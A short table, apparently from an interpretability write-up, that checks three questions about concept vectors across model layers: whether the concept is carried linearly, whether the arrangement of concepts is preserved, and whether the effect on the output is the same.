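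| Is the concept carried linearly? | Fit a regression map without the concept, then test it on labelled examples and against mismatched concepts | Yes, the mapped cosine is 1 |
| Is the arrangement of concepts preserved? | Take the cosines between concepts within each layer and compare them across layers | No, the cosine between the two concepts rises from 0 to 0.949 |
| Is the effect on the output the same? | Insert each layer's native vector at its own layer and compare the changes in all token scores, or estimate them with an output-defined map | Yes, both vectors reach the output as $(1, 3)$ |
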